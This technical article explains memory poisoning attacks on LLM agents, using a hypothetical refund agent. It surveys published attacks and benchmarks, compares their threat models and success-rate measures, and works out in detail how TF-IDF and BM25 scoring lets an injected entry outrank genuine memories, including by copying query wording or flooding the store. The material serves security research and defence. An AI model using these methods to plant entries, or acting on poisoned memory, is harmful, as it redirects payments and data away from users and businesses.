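# How Much an Attacker Must Know to Poison an AI Agent's Memory

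## How an agent's memory is written, searched and used

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read e-mails, query databases or issue payments. The model can use only what is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, which is lost when the session ends. Many agents therefore keep a long-term memory, a store of entries that persists across sessions, and retrieve the entries relevant to the current task. In a memory poisoning attack, the attacker gets a false or harmful entry into this store, and the agent acts on it in a later session as if it were reliable experience. How much the attacker must know depends on how entries get into the store and how they are retrieved.

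*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows planted text through five open-source memory systems, uses much the same loop on a fixed schedule. The agent searches its memory before a session, works through the session, and writes to memory at the end.

### One entry in a refund agent

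A hypothetical agent handles refunds for an online shop. A customer reports that a glass kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, asks for a photo, learns from the supplier's portal that the supplier does not want broken glass back, and refunds the customer. When the session ends, a separate model call reads the transcript and writes one line to the agent's memory store: "For broken glassware, ask for a photo, refund, and do not request a return."

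On Thursday another customer writes that a vase came in pieces. The system turns the message into a query. A component called the retriever scores several thousand stored entries against the query and returns the k best, known as the top-k. Suppose k is 3 and Monday's line is one of the entries returned. The system puts all three into the model's context beside the customer's message. The agent then asks for a photo and refunds the vase without sending a return label, although nobody at the shop told it to do so that day.

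Agents differ in how they decide what to write to memory. According to Du, some systems follow fixed rules, such as summarising after a set number of turns, others let the model call a memory tool, and a few train the model to manage its memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, classify writes by what triggers them. The trigger may be an explicit instruction to remember something, or a standing policy in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) to save whatever seems relevant. The agent may also condense its history when the context fills up or the session closes, or turn a task it has just completed into a reusable skill. The stored text often differs from what the agent read, because memory systems extract facts, rewrite them and merge them with older entries. Yang and colleagues therefore count a planted instruction as present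 whether it survives word for word, in paraphrase or only in part.

Du notes that the user's immediate message is often a poor query because it can leave out the subject. For example, a customer who writes "it happened again" hasn't mentioned kettles. Some systems have a model rewrite the message before searching, or send several queries and combine the results. An injected entry, one whose content the attacker chose, may therefore have to match text that no user typed.

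Retrievers score entries by shared words, by the closeness of vectors that represent meaning, or by both. They rank by similarity without checking whether the entries can be trusted, as *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out. The number of entries retrieved, k, is usually small. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping agent that retrieved three past records per request, a health-records agent that retrieved four, and a question-answering agent that retrieved five. In a store of thousands, an entry has to outrank nearly all the others to reach the model.

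### Facts, records and procedures

Memories differ in what they hold. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) defines semantic memory as what the agent knows, episodic memory as what happened, and procedural memory as how to act. Dash and colleagues call these factual, experience and procedural memory.

Du illustrates all three kinds with a support agent like the one above. A fact might be that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for an express replacement. A record of a past task is one customer's case, with the steps taken and the outcome. A stored procedure is the script for processing a return. The kinds overlap, since an agent that has handled hundreds of similar cases may condense them into a rule. The agent in the kettle example did so after only one case, and nothing in the design prevents this.

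A false entry has a different effect in each kind of memory. A false fact gives the agent a wrong premise. A false record gives it a bad example to imitate. The agents that Dong and colleagues attacked, for instance, place past requests and the reasoning that answered them ahead of the new request as worked examples. A false procedure supplies the steps the agent follows, and Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory the higher-impact target because it governs execution directly.

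### Searched memory and loaded memory

The refund agent searches its store, but other agents load some or all of their memory into every session, whatever the request. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested three designs. One runs a top-k search by similarity, and another, which the paper attributes to ChatGPT, puts every stored memory into the context. In the third, which falls between these two, a separate model picks out the relevant memories.

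An entry in loaded memory will reach the model next time without having to rank highly in a search, so the attacker doesn't need to predict the next request. Dash and colleagues compared two agent systems, HERMES and OpenClaw, running the same language model. HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt when a session starts; OpenClaw, in their account, retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool. Once a harmful entry was in the store, it changed behaviour in a follow-up session 64.70% of the time on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw, averaged over types of attack. They attribute the high HERMES figure to automatic loading. But the two systems differ less clearly than this account suggests, because OpenClaw's documentation describes a long-term memory file that the agent also loads at the start of each session, alongside daily notes, at least in the version it covers.

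When part of the memory is always loaded, the attacker's difficulty comes earlier, in getting text into that part, because its room is limited. Letta, one of the five systems in MemoryDojo, keeps a core memory permanently in context. In runs of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues found that planted text still appeared in more than half of Letta's sessions late in the run, while it faded in most of the other systems. When they first filled the memories with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of Letta's sessions containing planted text fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the attacker's aim was never fulfilled in a later session. They suggest that existing memories affect which new information Letta promotes to its core.

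### Routes into the store

The most direct way to poison an agent's memory is to write to the database that holds it. For their AgentPoison attack, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed partial access to the database, enough to add between 2 and 20 entries in their main experiments. They had in mind a memory hosted by an outside company, or a knowledge base built on pages that anyone can edit. In the refund shop, this attacker might work for the firm that runs the database.

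Dong and colleagues thought such access unrealistic and gave their attacker only an ordinary user's account. When the agent answers the attacker's requests, the system stores each request with the agent's reasoning as a record that it may later retrieve for another user. This attack depends on all users sharing one memory. If the shop keeps a separate store for each customer, the attacker's records cannot reach another customer unless the attacker takes over that customer's account, a possibility Dong and colleagues raise.

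The remaining route is through outside content, which doesn't require the attacker to communicate with the agent. Pulipaka and colleagues assume the attacker controls a document, web page, e-mail or code repository that the user asks the assistant to process. Yang and colleagues append the planted text to a single tool result and change nothing afterwards. An attacker could reach the refund agent through a supplier's web page or a customer's attachment.

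An attacker who writes to memory directly chooses the wording of the entry. Attackers on the other two routes supply material from which the system writes its own entry, so they cannot be sure what the entry will contain.

### The difference from prompt injection

The outside-content route begins like an ordinary prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads and the model follows them. An ordinary injection ends with the session and must re-enter the context to work again, whereas memory poisoning, as Dash and colleagues put it, requires only one successful write. Yang and colleagues give the example of an e-mail that misstates where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without long-term memory may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference may leak every invoice from then on, long after the e-mail has left the context.

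They tested A-MEM, a system of linked notes, with planted text that they had not tuned. The system carried out the attacker's aim in 25.27% of the sessions where the text first arrived and in 21.02% of later sessions. The delayed effect was somewhat weaker per session, but 45.70% of runs contained at least one later session in which the attack succeeded, because the entry had many chances to take effect.

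The delay also makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to write the entry before the request that will retrieve it exists. An attacker who injects a prompt, by contrast, can often fit it to the task in which the agent will read it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the poisoned entry as dormant until a later request retrieves it, and *MemPoison* (2026) defines the attack partly by the separation between the turn that plants an entry and the turn that does harm.

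### Three rates and their product

An injected entry succeeds only if the system stores it, the retriever returns it, and the agent acts on it. Each condition has a rate, and Pulipaka and colleagues define all three:

- The storage rate is the share of attempts after which the store holds an entry with the attacker's meaning.
- The retrieval rate is the share of stored entries that come back for a later request.
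- The use rate is the share of cases in which the agent acts on the entry, counting only those in which it came back.

The second and third are conditional on the step before, so the chance of overall success is their product with the first:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(used, given stored and retrieved)

Suppose the rates of storage, retrieval and use are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, which are invented numbers. Overall success is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 leave an entry in the store, and the agent retrieves 450 of those entries for the later request and acts on 135. Perfect storage would raise the total only to 150, while doubling the use rate would raise it to 270.

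The three steps can depend on one another, but the formula works only if each rate is conditional on the step before, and published rates often are not. Yang and colleagues compute retrieval over all later sessions, including those in runs where the system never stored the planted text, so their retrieval rate already accounts for storage. For Graphiti, which keeps memories as a graph of related facts, planted text came back in 33.43% of later sessions and the agent acted on it in 23.21% of those, which gives 7.76%, the overall figure they report. For Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, the same calculation gives 56.70% × 13.93% = 7.90%. Multiplying that by Mem0's storage rate of 60.75% would count storage twice and give 4.8%.

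The two systems have similar overall results for different reasons. Graphiti stored the planted text in 98.39% of runs but returned it in only about a third of later sessions. Mem0 often failed to store the text, but when it did, it returned it in roughly 93% of later sessions. The Mem0 figure is approximate because it comes from dividing one published rate by the other, and the runs differ in length.

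Multiplying rates from separate experiments gives only an approximate overall rate. Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval and use separately from storage because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, stored only 15 of the entries aimed at agent actions, too few to measure the later steps. They also report the combined rate of storage, retrieval and use. For entries aimed at agent actions, it ranged from 3.0% to 66.0% depending on the model when later requests were on a related topic.

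The most familiar number in this literature, the "attack success rate" or ASR, has no settled meaning at all.

| Source | Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ASR-r | Requests for which every returned entry is poisoned |
| Chen and colleagues | ASR-a | Requests that produce the attacker's action, given successful retrieval |
| Chen and colleagues | ASR-t | Requests that end in the intended harm, such as a collision |
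| Dong and colleagues | ASR | Later requests answered with the attacker's reasoning, after a whole series of injection attempts |
| Dash and colleagues | ASR | Attempts that leave the attacker's instruction in the store |
| Yang and colleagues | ASR | Success in the session where the planted text arrives, before memory plays any part |

Retrieval and use can be confused even within one paper. AgentPoison's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, while its introduction gives 82% for retrieval and 63% end to end. Dash and colleagues call their second measure "retrieval success", but it counts changed behaviour after a successful write, so it measures retrieval and use together.

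Their results show how misleading a storage rate can be on its own. In one class of attack, the planted instruction takes effect when the user gives a common affirmative reply. The storage rate (ASR) for this class was 67.89% on OpenClaw and 76.00% on HERMES, but the share of stored entries that went on to change behaviour was 13.79% on OpenClaw and 92.76% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES.

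## What an attacker can know, and how knowledge differs from access

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's aims, access and knowledge. It has to treat access and knowledge separately, because having one doesn't imply having the other. For example, someone who runs a supplier's website that the refund agent reads when it handles returns can put text in front of the agent, but may never have seen a customer's message. A former employee who answered the shop's support e-mails can predict what customers will write, but no longer has any way to put text in front of the agent. The threat model also has to specify what the attacker knows about.

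### Six objects of knowledge

An attacker may know something about users' future queries, the retriever, the rules for storing entries, the entries already stored, the agent's task and tools, and the underlying model. Each matters for different steps of the attack.

Knowing future queries helps an attacker get an entry retrieved, because the retriever scores each entry by comparing it with the query. This knowledge includes the words customers use as well as the subjects they raise. Both people above may expect complaints about broken goods, but only the former employee knows whether customers tend to write "damaged" or "in bits". If the system rewrites messages before searching, even an attacker who knows a message word for word has to guess the query.

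Knowing more about the retriever also helps an attacker get planted text retrieved. An attacker may know only that the agent searches by similarity, or may also know which embedding model (the trained model that turns texts into vectors) it uses. Some attackers can send texts to that model and see the vectors, and others have its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the model is open, an attacker who knows its name can download the weights. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025), a study of attacks on embedding search, reports that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time were open source.

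The storage rules decide whether a planted text survives the write, and in what form. Knowing them helps with storage, and also with retrieval when the system rewrites entries, because the retriever then compares the query with the rewritten version. Some of this knowledge is easy to come by. Dash and colleagues set out what an attacker needs for each kind of write they distinguish:

- To exploit explicit instructions to remember something, the attacker need only know that the agent follows natural-language instructions.
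- A standing policy to save relevant material calls for text that seems to fit the policy, but the attacker doesn't need its exact wording.
- For writes that happen when the context fills up, the attacker has to estimate how much text will fill it, which observable limits reveal.
- For stored skills, it is enough to know that the agent turns completed tasks into skills.

Existing entries compete with the injected entry for the top-k places, so knowing them helps an attacker get it retrieved. They can also matter at the other steps, because a system may merge the injected entry with an old one or retrieve it alongside an old entry that contradicts it.

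Knowledge of the agent's task and tools mainly affects use. An entry instructing the refund agent to issue store credit has no effect if the agent has no tool for issuing it. Knowledge of the underlying model also affects use, because the model determines whether the agent acts on an entry, and it affects storage wherever a model determines what is saved. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to give a chosen answer when a planted text is in its context.

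### Three levels of query knowledge

Ben-Tov and Sharif divide query knowledge into levels. They studied search over document collections rather than agent memories, but the levels apply to both. Call the range of queries that the attacker hopes to affect D, and the list of queries that the attacker actually holds Q. The attacker wants to maximise

P(at least one injected text is in the top k for q), where q is a query drawn from D.

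The attacker cannot calculate this probability without seeing the rest of the collection, and usually doesn't have every query in D either, so they prepare the injected text using Q. The levels differ in how Q relates to D.

- At "knows all", D contains only the queries in Q, each equally likely. Ben-Tov and Sharif place several earlier attacks here, most of them aimed at a single query.
- At "knows what", D takes in every query about some concept, potentially an infinite number. The attacker holds a small sample, which may be synthetic.
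- At "knows (almost) nothing", D ranges over unrelated subjects, such as politics, entertainment, finance and art. The attacker again holds a sample and hopes that the text will also work for queries outside it.

They focus on "knows what" because it matches what such attackers usually want. Someone spreading falsehoods about a public figure, for example, wants to reach everyone who asks about that figure, however they word the question. For the refund agent, the levels would correspond to one customer's exact sentence about a cracked kettle, any complaint about goods damaged in the post, and anything a customer might write to the shop.

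Even at the lowest level, where the attacker "knows (almost) nothing" about the queries, the attacker has a sample. The levels cover only one of the six objects of knowledge, the queries. At every level, Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacker has the retriever's weights, and so knows everything about the retriever, but cannot read the collection.

### Access and control

Access here means the ability to get text into the store, and it also comes in degrees. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, separates direct control of what the memory stores from influence over what the agent observes, and treats direct control as the stronger assumption. Access also varies in how much text the attacker can add. Ben-Tov and Sharif let their attacker add only a tiny share of the collection, for example one passage for every 100,000 already there.

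The word "access" causes confusion because researchers also use "white-box access" to mean that an attacker can inspect the weights of a retriever or model. By the definition above, that is knowledge, since inspecting weights doesn't put anything into the store. Reading the store also counts as knowledge. In practice, access often brings knowledge, because someone who can write to a database can often read it too, and someone who can question an agent learns from its answers. Researchers who grant write access in a threat model should therefore state whether the attacker can also read the store or see the agent's replies.

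Control is the ability to change something that the attacker would otherwise have to predict, most importantly the user's query. In some published attacks, control largely replaces the knowledge of queries that other attacks rely on.

### A trigger in the user's query

In AgentPoison, the attack by Chen and colleagues, each injected record contains an ordinary query with a short trigger phrase added. The agent is meant to retrieve these records whenever a user's query contains the same phrase, and to behave normally otherwise. In the main experiments, the triggers were two to six tokens (words or parts of words) long. The attacker must be able to get the trigger into the user's query, but doesn't need to predict what the query will be about, because the trigger steers the search towards the injected records.

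Chen and colleagues don't explain in their threat model how the trigger gets into an innocent user's query. Dong and colleagues exclude tampering with other users' queries from theirs, and Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *POISONCRAFT*, call it infeasible in most real-world scenarios. That seems right when the attacker has to get the trigger into someone else's query. But an attacker who is also a customer of the refund shop could type the trigger into their own complaint, and the shop would bear the loss.

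Even with a trigger, the attacker needs some knowledge. Chen and colleagues choose the trigger using a sample of ordinary queries and the centres of the clusters that existing entries form in the embedding model's vector space. Finding those centres requires some knowledge of what the store holds, or a similar store to stand in for it. In their threat model, the attacker has access to the embedding model's internals and partial access to the database. They may intend the database access to include reading as well as writing, but they don't say so.

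### "Query blindness" with a sample of queries

Shao and colleagues attack systems that answer questions from a searchable collection of documents, aiming to make the model recommend a particular website whatever the user asks. They list "Query Blindness" among the attacker's constraints, meaning the attacker has no access to the content, topic or intent of users' queries. But in the same list they give the attacker a "shadow query set", a separate collection of queries that approximates the distribution of real ones. The attacker therefore cannot see individual queries but has a good idea of their usual subjects and vocabulary. This corresponds to "knows (almost) nothing" on Ben-Tov and Sharif's scale, a level at which the attacker also has a sample.

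How much an attacker can learn from the sample depends on how closely it resembles the real queries. "Query-blind" could describe an attacker who has a thousand complaints to another online shop or one who has a thousand general web searches. The first would probably learn most of what they could from the refund shop's own inbox, while the second would learn far less.

Shao and colleagues also compare earlier attacks by what they depend on, treating the exact query and its topic as separate yes-or-no items. They mark the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) as independent of the query's topic, although it assumes that the attacker knows the exact question. Anyone who knows the question also knows its topic, so a graded scale like Ben-Tov and Sharif's suits query knowledge better than separate yes-or-no items.

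### Learning by asking

In MINJA, Dong and colleagues attack a shared memory from an ordinary user's account. The attacker picks a term that the victim's queries will contain, such as a patient's ID number, and wants the agent to treat any query containing it as though it named a different patient. The attacker must know the exact term but nothing else in the request. This knowledge belongs under "knows what", though an ID number picks out a narrower set of queries than a topic does.

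The attacker learns more about the task and the model's behaviour during the attack. Each reply shows whether the agent has followed the intended reasoning, so the attacker can check progress before sending the next request. The threat model describes this as ordinary use, even though it adds to the attacker's knowledge.

An attacker who is a user also has some control over what the agent stores. In the agents that Dong and colleagues describe, whether the system stores a finished request depends partly on the user's feedback, and an attacker who is planting records gives that feedback. Someone who can only plant text on a web page has neither advantage. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memories from their study and class them as a stronger threat model.

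### Guessing from a product page

An outsider who has never used the refund agent can learn from the shop's website that it handles refunds, returns and damaged deliveries, then write down fifty questions customers are likely to ask. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) similarly assumes that the attacker knows the questions the agent is likely to receive, and calls this realistic for an assistant with a known purpose. The attacker words the planted content to match those questions, but cannot read the user's private memories and doesn't use the embedding model or any feedback to improve the wording.

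"The questions the agent is likely to be asked" could mean their subjects ("knows what") or their exact wording ("knows all"). An outsider can infer only the subjects from a product page. They would expect a complaint about a broken vase, but not that a customer would write "it happened again".

Requests to some assistants are easier to guess because everybody uses them for the same things. *When Agents Remember Too Much* aims its planted entries at requests such as sending an e-mail or scheduling a meeting. Pulipaka and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker can list plausible queries related to the attack's goal. All these attackers fit "knows what", with a sample of requests they made up.

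An attacker can also invent a substitute for the victim's memory. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows the expected subject area of the queries, such as finance or medicine, but not the victim's memories, internal prompts or retrieval rules. The attacker builds a "shadow" memory from the attack's goal and the expected subject, then uses it to test how well planted text survives storage, retrieval and use. The shadow memory is a guess at the real one, and the attacker has nothing that shows how accurate it is.

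### What eight studies grant the attacker

The table lists the assumptions of eight studies under the six headings. "Method" marks knowledge that the attack procedure uses but the threat-model section doesn't list, and "unstated" means that neither the section nor the procedure settles the point. In the first column, Sleeper Memory Poisoning is the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues, MPBench is the benchmark by Dash and colleagues, and InjecMEM is the attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which plants a record through a single interaction with the agent.

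| Study | Future queries | Retriever | Storage rules | Existing entries | Task and tools | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues | Must contain the trigger; sample of ordinary queries (method) | Full internals | Unstated; attacker adds records directly | Cluster centres (method) | The agent's task (method) | Output probabilities or repeated outputs (method) |
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | Exact questions | Nothing in one setting, parameters in the other | Unstated; attacker adds texts directly | None | Unstated | None; cannot query it |
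| MINJA, Dong and colleagues | One term they will contain | Unstated | Unstated; attacker gives feedback as a user | Unstated; cannot edit them | What an ordinary user sees | Unstated |
| POISONCRAFT, Shao and colleagues | No real queries; a similar sample | Full internals | Unstated; attacker adds documents directly | None | Unstated | No parameters or gradients |
| Sleeper Memory Poisoning, Pulipaka and colleagues | Absent from later sessions; plausible queries (method) | None | None; sees whether trial writes succeed (method) | None | No system prompt | No weights |
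| MPBench, Dash and colleagues | Unstated | Public documentation | General behaviour of each kind of write | None | Public documentation | None, including which model it is |
| InjecMEM, Tian and colleagues | Topic | Only that the agent searches by query | Only that the agent logs interactions | None | Unstated | Full internals |
| MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues, tuned attack | Kinds of task (method) | Description (method) | Description (method) | None from the target; traces from test runs (method) | Description (method) | Test runs on the target model (method) |

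Yang and colleagues' paper has no separate section on what the attacker knows. The row describes the tuned version of their attack, in which a language model revises the planted text over several rounds. That model receives descriptions of the memory system and the kinds of work the agent does, and it learns from test runs in an imitation environment. Yang and colleagues withhold the benchmark's tasks and rename the tools. The attacker therefore knows how the system works in general but not which requests the agent will receive.

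The "Existing entries" column varies least. No study explicitly lets its attacker read the whole store, and only AgentPoison's method uses the target's entries. The assumptions in the "Future queries" column range from knowing the exact question to none stated, so success rates from different rows are not directly comparable.

"Black-box" means different things across the rows. When Zou and colleagues apply it to the retriever, the attacker can neither see the retriever's parameters nor query it. Shao and colleagues apply it to the language model, whose parameters and gradients the attacker cannot see, but the attacker can fully inspect the retriever. Tian and colleagues apply it to the memory system, including its embedding model, and give the attacker access to the language model's internals.

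Pulipaka and colleagues use "black-box" to describe the attacker's overall position, which is to work without the model's weights, system prompt, storage system, retriever or stored memories. But their method for improving the planted instructions requires seeing whether trial attempts write to memory, which Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker could not do. Dash and colleagues' attacker doesn't know which model the agent runs but can interact with the system and read its documentation. Chen and colleagues call an OpenAI embedding model black-box because it is available only through an interface that accepts texts and returns vectors. For a black-box language model, they replace output probabilities with a count of how often the model outputs the target action, which requires running it repeatedly.

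The label "black-box" doesn't specify what the attacker knows about the queries. Zou and colleagues describe their black-box setting as a very strong threat model, and the attacker in it cannot use the retriever or the language model. But the attacker does know the exact question, an assumption that Shao and colleagues call highly unrealistic.

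## How TF-IDF and BM25 rank an injected entry

How much an attacker gains from knowing the exact question depends on the retriever. For retrievers that match words, a short calculation gives the answer. TF-IDF and BM25 score each entry by the words it shares with the query, and a shared word counts for more if few other entries contain it. Neither method uses word order or meaning.

### Weighting a word by its rarity

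The practice of giving rare words more weight goes back to *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval* (Spärck Jones, 1972), which examined three test collections that each had some very common words. In one collection, the word stem "flow-" occurred in 144 of 200 documents, so a match on it was weak evidence that a document was relevant. Deleting such words from users' requests reduced the highest recall (share of relevant documents found) that the search could reach by at least 30 per cent, because users relied on those words. Spärck Jones instead kept every word and gave matches on rare words a higher value. In the 200-document collection, a word found in 90 documents had a weight of 2, and a word found in three had a weight of 7.

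Her weights were whole numbers. Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, gives the form that people now cite most often:

idf(t) = ln(N / df(t))

Here N is the number of entries in the store, and df(t), the document frequency, is the number of entries that contain the word t. A word that appears in every entry has a weight of ln 1, which is zero. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking.

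TF-IDF multiplies this weight by the term frequency, tf, which is how often the word occurs in the text at hand:

w(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t)

Salton and Buckley (1988), in *Term-Weighting Approaches in Automatic Text Retrieval*, add a correction for length, since a long document contains more words and so matches more queries by chance. With their correction, the score of an entry d for a query q is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

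cos(q, d) = Σ w(t, q) w(t, d) / (√Σ w(t, q)² × √Σ w(t, d)²)

Only words that appear in both the query and the entry add to the numerator. Every word in the entry adds to the last square root, which is the length of the entry's vector. An attacker therefore raises the entry's score by adding words from the query and lowers it slightly by adding other words.

TF-IDF is a family of scoring formulas. Salton and Buckley tried 1,800 combinations of term frequency, rarity and length correction, of which 287 were distinct. An attacker who learns that a memory uses TF-IDF still doesn't know the exact formula, but the common versions behave in much the same way.

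### One query and four entries

Suppose the refund agent's store holds 1,000 entries. A customer complains of being billed twice, and the system turns the complaint into the query "customer duplicate invoice refund". The invented document frequencies below give these weights:

| Word | Entries that contain it | idf |
|---|---|---|
| duplicate | 5 | 5.30 |
| refund | 20 | 3.91 |
| card | 40 | 3.22 |
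| invoice | 50 | 3.00 |
| issued | 60 | 2.81 |
| policy | 100 | 2.30 |
| help | 250 | 1.39 |
| please | 300 | 1.20 |
| customer | 400 | 0.92 |

One of the four competing entries is a genuine memory of an earlier case. The other three come from attackers who know progressively more about the query, and each of these includes the word "policy" because the attacker wants the agent to read the entry as a rule. No word appears more than once in an entry.

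| Who wrote the entry | Words | Shared with the query | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker who knows the general setting | customer, please, help, policy | customer | 0.04 |
| Attacker who knows the task | customer, refund, invoice, policy | customer, refund, invoice | 0.62 |
| The agent, after a genuine case | duplicate, refund, issued, card | duplicate, refund | 0.76 |
| Attacker who knows the wording | customer, duplicate, invoice, refund, policy | all four | 0.95 |

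The words that the query shares with the genuine memory contribute 5.30² + 3.91² = 43.4 to the dot product. The query vector has a length of 7.29 and the memory vector a length of 7.85, so their cosine is 43.4 / (7.29 × 7.85) = 0.76.

The entry written by the attacker who knows the task contains three of the query's four words but still ranks below a memory that contains two, because it lacks "duplicate". That word accounts for 53% of the query vector's squared length, while "customer" accounts for less than 2%. An entry containing only the word "duplicate" would score 0.73. "Duplicate" is also the hardest of the four words for an attacker to predict from the shop's website, because it is specific to one kind of complaint.

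The example favors this attacker by assuming that "refund" is rare. In the memory of an agent that does little except refunds, the word could occur in 800 of the 1,000 entries. Its weight would then be 0.22, and the attacker's entry would score 0.41 against 0.67 for the genuine memory. More generally, the words that an outsider would associate with an agent's work may be common throughout its memory. Spärck Jones found this pattern in a collection about information science, where the most frequent stem was "index-".

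Her figures also suggest that users tend to phrase requests in common words. In the collection of 200 documents, the average vocabulary word occurred in nine documents, while the average word in a request occurred in 31.6. In the information-science collection, the figures were 6.1 and 44.8. An attacker who guesses at the users' vocabulary will probably get many of the common words right but gain little from them.

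Copying the query works so well because genuine texts rarely match all of it. Requests in Spärck Jones's collections averaged 5.3 to 6.9 words, but the relevant documents that the search retrieved matched only 1.8 to 3.6 of them. Their writers had not seen the requests, whereas an attacker who knows the wording can include every word.

### The price of additional words

To do harm, an entry usually needs some words that the query lacks, such as the name of a payee. If each added word has a weight of 4, the weight of a word found in about 18 of the 1,000 entries, two would cut the best injected entry's score from 0.95 to 0.77, just ahead of the genuine memory. A third would put it behind at 0.71, and six in total would cut it to 0.59.

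Rarer added words lower the entry's score more. Six common words with a weight of 1 would leave the score at 0.91. A bank account number that appears nowhere else in the store has the highest possible weight, about 6.9, and would lower the score to roughly 0.7 on its own. But some harmful entries need hardly any added words. Word matching ignores order, and many systems discard very common words such as "not" before scoring, so an entry that reverses the shop's rule on duplicate invoices can score exactly as well as the rule itself.

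An attacker who doesn't know the query's wording can cover more of the subject, but this also adds words that aren't in the query, which lower the entry's TF-IDF score. Tian and colleagues, whose attacker knows only the topic, observe that questions within one domain, such as health, vary widely in vocabulary, so they plant a text that covers the domain broadly. Their target combines keyword and embedding signals. Under TF-IDF alone, suppose every word has the same weight, the query has n words, and the entry has m different words, h of which are in the query. The cosine is then h / √(m × n). A four-word entry that contains three words of a four-word query scores 0.75, while an entry that needs 25 words to include all four scores 0.40.

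TF-IDF and BM25 give no credit for synonyms. Suppose the next customer writes "you charged my card twice, I want my money back". The entry that scored 0.95 shares no words with this message and scores zero, so an agent that returns only matching entries won't show it to the model. The genuine memory still scores above zero because it contains "card". Salton and Buckley discuss using a thesaurus that groups related words under one heading, but conclude that workable methods for building one for a subject of reasonable scope were lacking. Embedding search can now match many related words by comparing learned vectors.

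### Wearing down a rare word

A word's weight depends on the whole store, so it changes as entries are added. If 50 more entries containing "duplicate" arrive, the word is in 55 of 1,050 entries and its idf falls from 5.30 to 2.95. An attacker could cause this by flooding the store, and so could an ordinary billing fault that brings in 50 complaints.

After the flood, matching "duplicate" adds less to the score of both the genuine memory and any injected entry that relies on the word. If the new entries contain none of the other words in the example, the genuine memory's score falls from 0.76 to 0.63. The entry from the attacker who knew only the task rises from 0.62 to 0.79 and overtakes it, because "refund" and "invoice" now account for more of the query's weight. The entry that copies the query falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. The 50 new entries may also take places in the top-k.

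Spärck Jones anticipated the general effect. She writes that as a collection grows, a term can be used so often that it no longer separates relevant documents from the rest, even though its meaning is as specific as before.

### Repetition and length in BM25

BM25 came out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others on Okapi, a retrieval system at City University in London. The name is short for "best matching". It keeps the rarity weight but treats repetition and length differently. The score of an entry is a sum over the words of the query:

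score(q, d) = Σ idf(t) × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl) + tf)

Here, dl is the entry's length in words, and avdl is the average entry length in the store. The constant k₁ sets how soon repeating a word stops adding much to the score, and b sets how strongly length counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Values of k₁ between about 1.2 and 2 and of b between 0.5 and 0.8 work well on many collections. Some versions multiply the fraction by k₁ + 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

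The fraction can never exceed 1, however often the word occurs. For an entry of average length with k₁ = 1.2, one mention gives 45% of a word's maximum contribution, two give 63%, three give 71% and ten give 89%. Repeating a rare word therefore raises its contribution to at most 2.2 times that of a single mention, and the added length reduces this gain. Plain TF-IDF doesn't cap a word's weight, but the cosine still limits the benefit. An entry that repeated "duplicate" endlessly would only approach the one-word entry's score of 0.73.

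The table gives BM25 scores for the same entries, with k₁ = 1.2, b = 0.75 and the idf values used above, in a store of very short entries and in one with longer entries. Only the order of the scores within a column is meaningful.

| Entry | TF-IDF cosine | BM25, average of 4 words | BM25, average of 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knows the setting | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Attacker knows the task | 0.62 | 3.56 | 5.29 |
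| Genuine memory | 0.76 | 4.19 | 6.22 |
| Attacker knows the wording | 0.95 | 5.41 | 8.60 |
| The same, with six more words | 0.59 | 3.48 | 7.31 |

The first four entries keep their order under both formulas. In the last row, the attacker can do better under BM25 than under TF-IDF. BM25 penalizes added words by their number, regardless of their rarity, so the account number that lowered the score so much under TF-IDF now lowers it no more than "please" does. BM25 also compares an entry's length with the store's average. In a store of four-word entries, the six additional words push the injected entry below the genuine memory, while in a store of 20-word entries it stays ahead. Agents that store long records of past sessions therefore leave more room for harmful content than agents that store one-line facts.

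### Smoothing, stemming and a fixed vocabulary

Many versions of TF-IDF smooth the idf by adding small constants to the counts. One common form is ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1, which gives even a word that appears in every entry a weight of 1. Common words then count for more, which raises the task-level entry's score from 0.62 to 0.65 and lowers the genuine memory's from 0.76 to 0.71, so the genuine memory still ranks higher.

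BM25 often uses a different correction. Robertson gives the general formula, which reduces to ln((N − df + 0.5) / (df + 0.5)) when the system has no information about which entries are relevant. This version lowers the weight of "customer" from 0.92 to 0.41 and gives a negative weight to any word found in more than half the entries. Unless the software sets a floor, an entry can lose points by sharing such a word with the query.

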